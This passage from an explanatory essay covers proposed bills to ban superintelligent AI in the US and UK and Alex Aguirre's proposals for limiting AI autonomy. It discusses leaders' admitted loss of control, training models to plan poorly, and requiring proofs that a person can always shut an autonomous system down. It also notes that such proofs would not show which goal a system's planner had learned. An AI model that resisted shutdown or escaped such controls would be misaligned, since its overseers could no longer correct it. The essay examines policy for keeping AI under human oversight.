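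Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he told reporters he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced systems while their leaders acknowledge losing control. These replies support a pause on the leading models, but they leave open how a court would distinguish a permitted medical model from a forbidden one if both ran on the same general model.

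Neither bill is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the American one, but says it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that repeatedly improves AI, which he thought might attract Republicans. That bill would focus on the route through automated research and leave the other routes unrestricted.

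More than 70 members of both houses of Britain's Parliament have asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government called the bill the wrong approach. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Burnham has since called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*), a principle that does not limit how general AI systems can be.

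The opposite objection, that the line would miss AGI, is harder to answer. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or capability tends to increase the other two, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He proposes training models to plan poorly or to decline questions about what to do. Gwern's argument about tools and agents suggests that customers would pay to have such limits removed.

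For systems that do act on their own, Aguirre would require developers to state a probability of failure and justify it, as engineers already do for other dangerous machines. Ideally they would justify it with a mathematical proof that, for example, a person can always shut the system down. This would move the burden of proof from the inspector to the developer. The port company would have to show what Quay can't do to the port, and nobody would have to decide whether Quay was general. Aguirre calls the programme very ambitious, because when he wrote, people could prove such things only for short programs and simple properties. AI has since made such proofs much easier to write for ordinary software, but a proof about the controls around Quay would not establish what goal its planner had learned.
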